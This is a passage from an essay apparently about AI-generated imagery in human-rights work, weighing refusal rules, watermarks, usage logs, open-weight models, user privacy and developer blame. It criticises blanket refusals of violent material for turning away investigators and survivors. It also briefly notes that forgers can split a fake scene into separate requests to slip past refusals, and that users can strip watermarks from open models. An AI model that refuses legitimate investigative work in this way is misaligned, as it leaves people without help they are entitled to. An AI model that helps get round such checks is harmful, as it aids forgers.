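Developers can also program a model to refuse some requests. A rule that blocks every violent scene would harm the people it was meant to protect. Investigators build visual reconstructions of attacks and use computer-generated images of weapons to train software that detects munitions. The makers of *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary, used AI to replace the faces of gay people fleeing persecution, so that viewers could see their expressions without learning who they were. A survivor may need a model to translate her account of torture.

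A better rule would depend on what the user asks the model to do with the material. Translating, transcribing or summarising a witness's words adds no false event to the record. OpenAI's published rules for its models broadly allow them to transform sensitive material that a user supplies. Generated footage of a massacre in a named town, made to look like shaky phone video and showing a real officer's face and a news agency's logo, has far fewer honest uses. A model could refuse to make it and offer an animation that nobody would mistake for a recording.

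Users can lie about their purpose, and a patient forger can request the parts of a fake scene separately, such as the soldiers, the street and the logo, so refusals will mainly stop careless forgers. If a developer tightens the rules to catch the rest, it will turn away more investigators, who tend to describe their work honestly and use the words that trigger filters. Appeals handled by staff who understand human rights work would reduce this harm. For most reconstructions, a durable mark is a better safeguard than a refusal.

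### Open models, privacy and blame

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the models on their own computer. A user can then delete the code that adds a watermark or retrain the model until the watermark disappears, and the developer never sees the output. This seriously limits marking, and limits logs even more. Both still have some use because many forgers use whatever service is convenient. The *Tehran Times*' fake satellite image, for example, still contained Google's watermark.

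Article 50 also applies to open models, although a regulator cannot watch what people do with a downloaded copy. From January 2027, California will forbid model-hosting websites from knowingly offering open models that do not add the required disclosures. This will make unmarked models less convenient to obtain, but it will not remove the copies people already have. The developer of an open model can still build the mark into the weights where possible and publish software that recognises the traces the model usually leaves.

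Logs put users at risk. A government that can find out who generated a fake image of a massacre can also find out who generated a cartoon of the president, or who used AI to blur protesters' faces. Storing image hashes separately from account details would help. Anyone with a real dispute could then learn whether a system had made a picture, but only a court order could reveal the user. A developer would also need to refuse or challenge orders from governments that punish critics, as platforms already have to do. If it cannot protect the account records, it should delete them early and keep only the hashes.

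The last objection, that forgers, liars and killers bear the main blame, is true, but it doesn't clear everyone else of responsibility. A court can hold both a forger and a careless company liable for the same beating, and the Guiding Principles apply to a company however guilty its customer is. The objection carries more weight the further a developer is from the harm, so it is strong for a company whose model nobody used but weak for one that kept serving a customer it knew was faking atrocities.

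Ismail's accuser did not use an AI model, so a watermark, a log or a refusal could not have protected Ismail. He needed a quick identity check by someone strangers would trust, and a reporter did this by video call. Developers could pay for more people to do this work in Arabic and other languages, even if no law requires them to.
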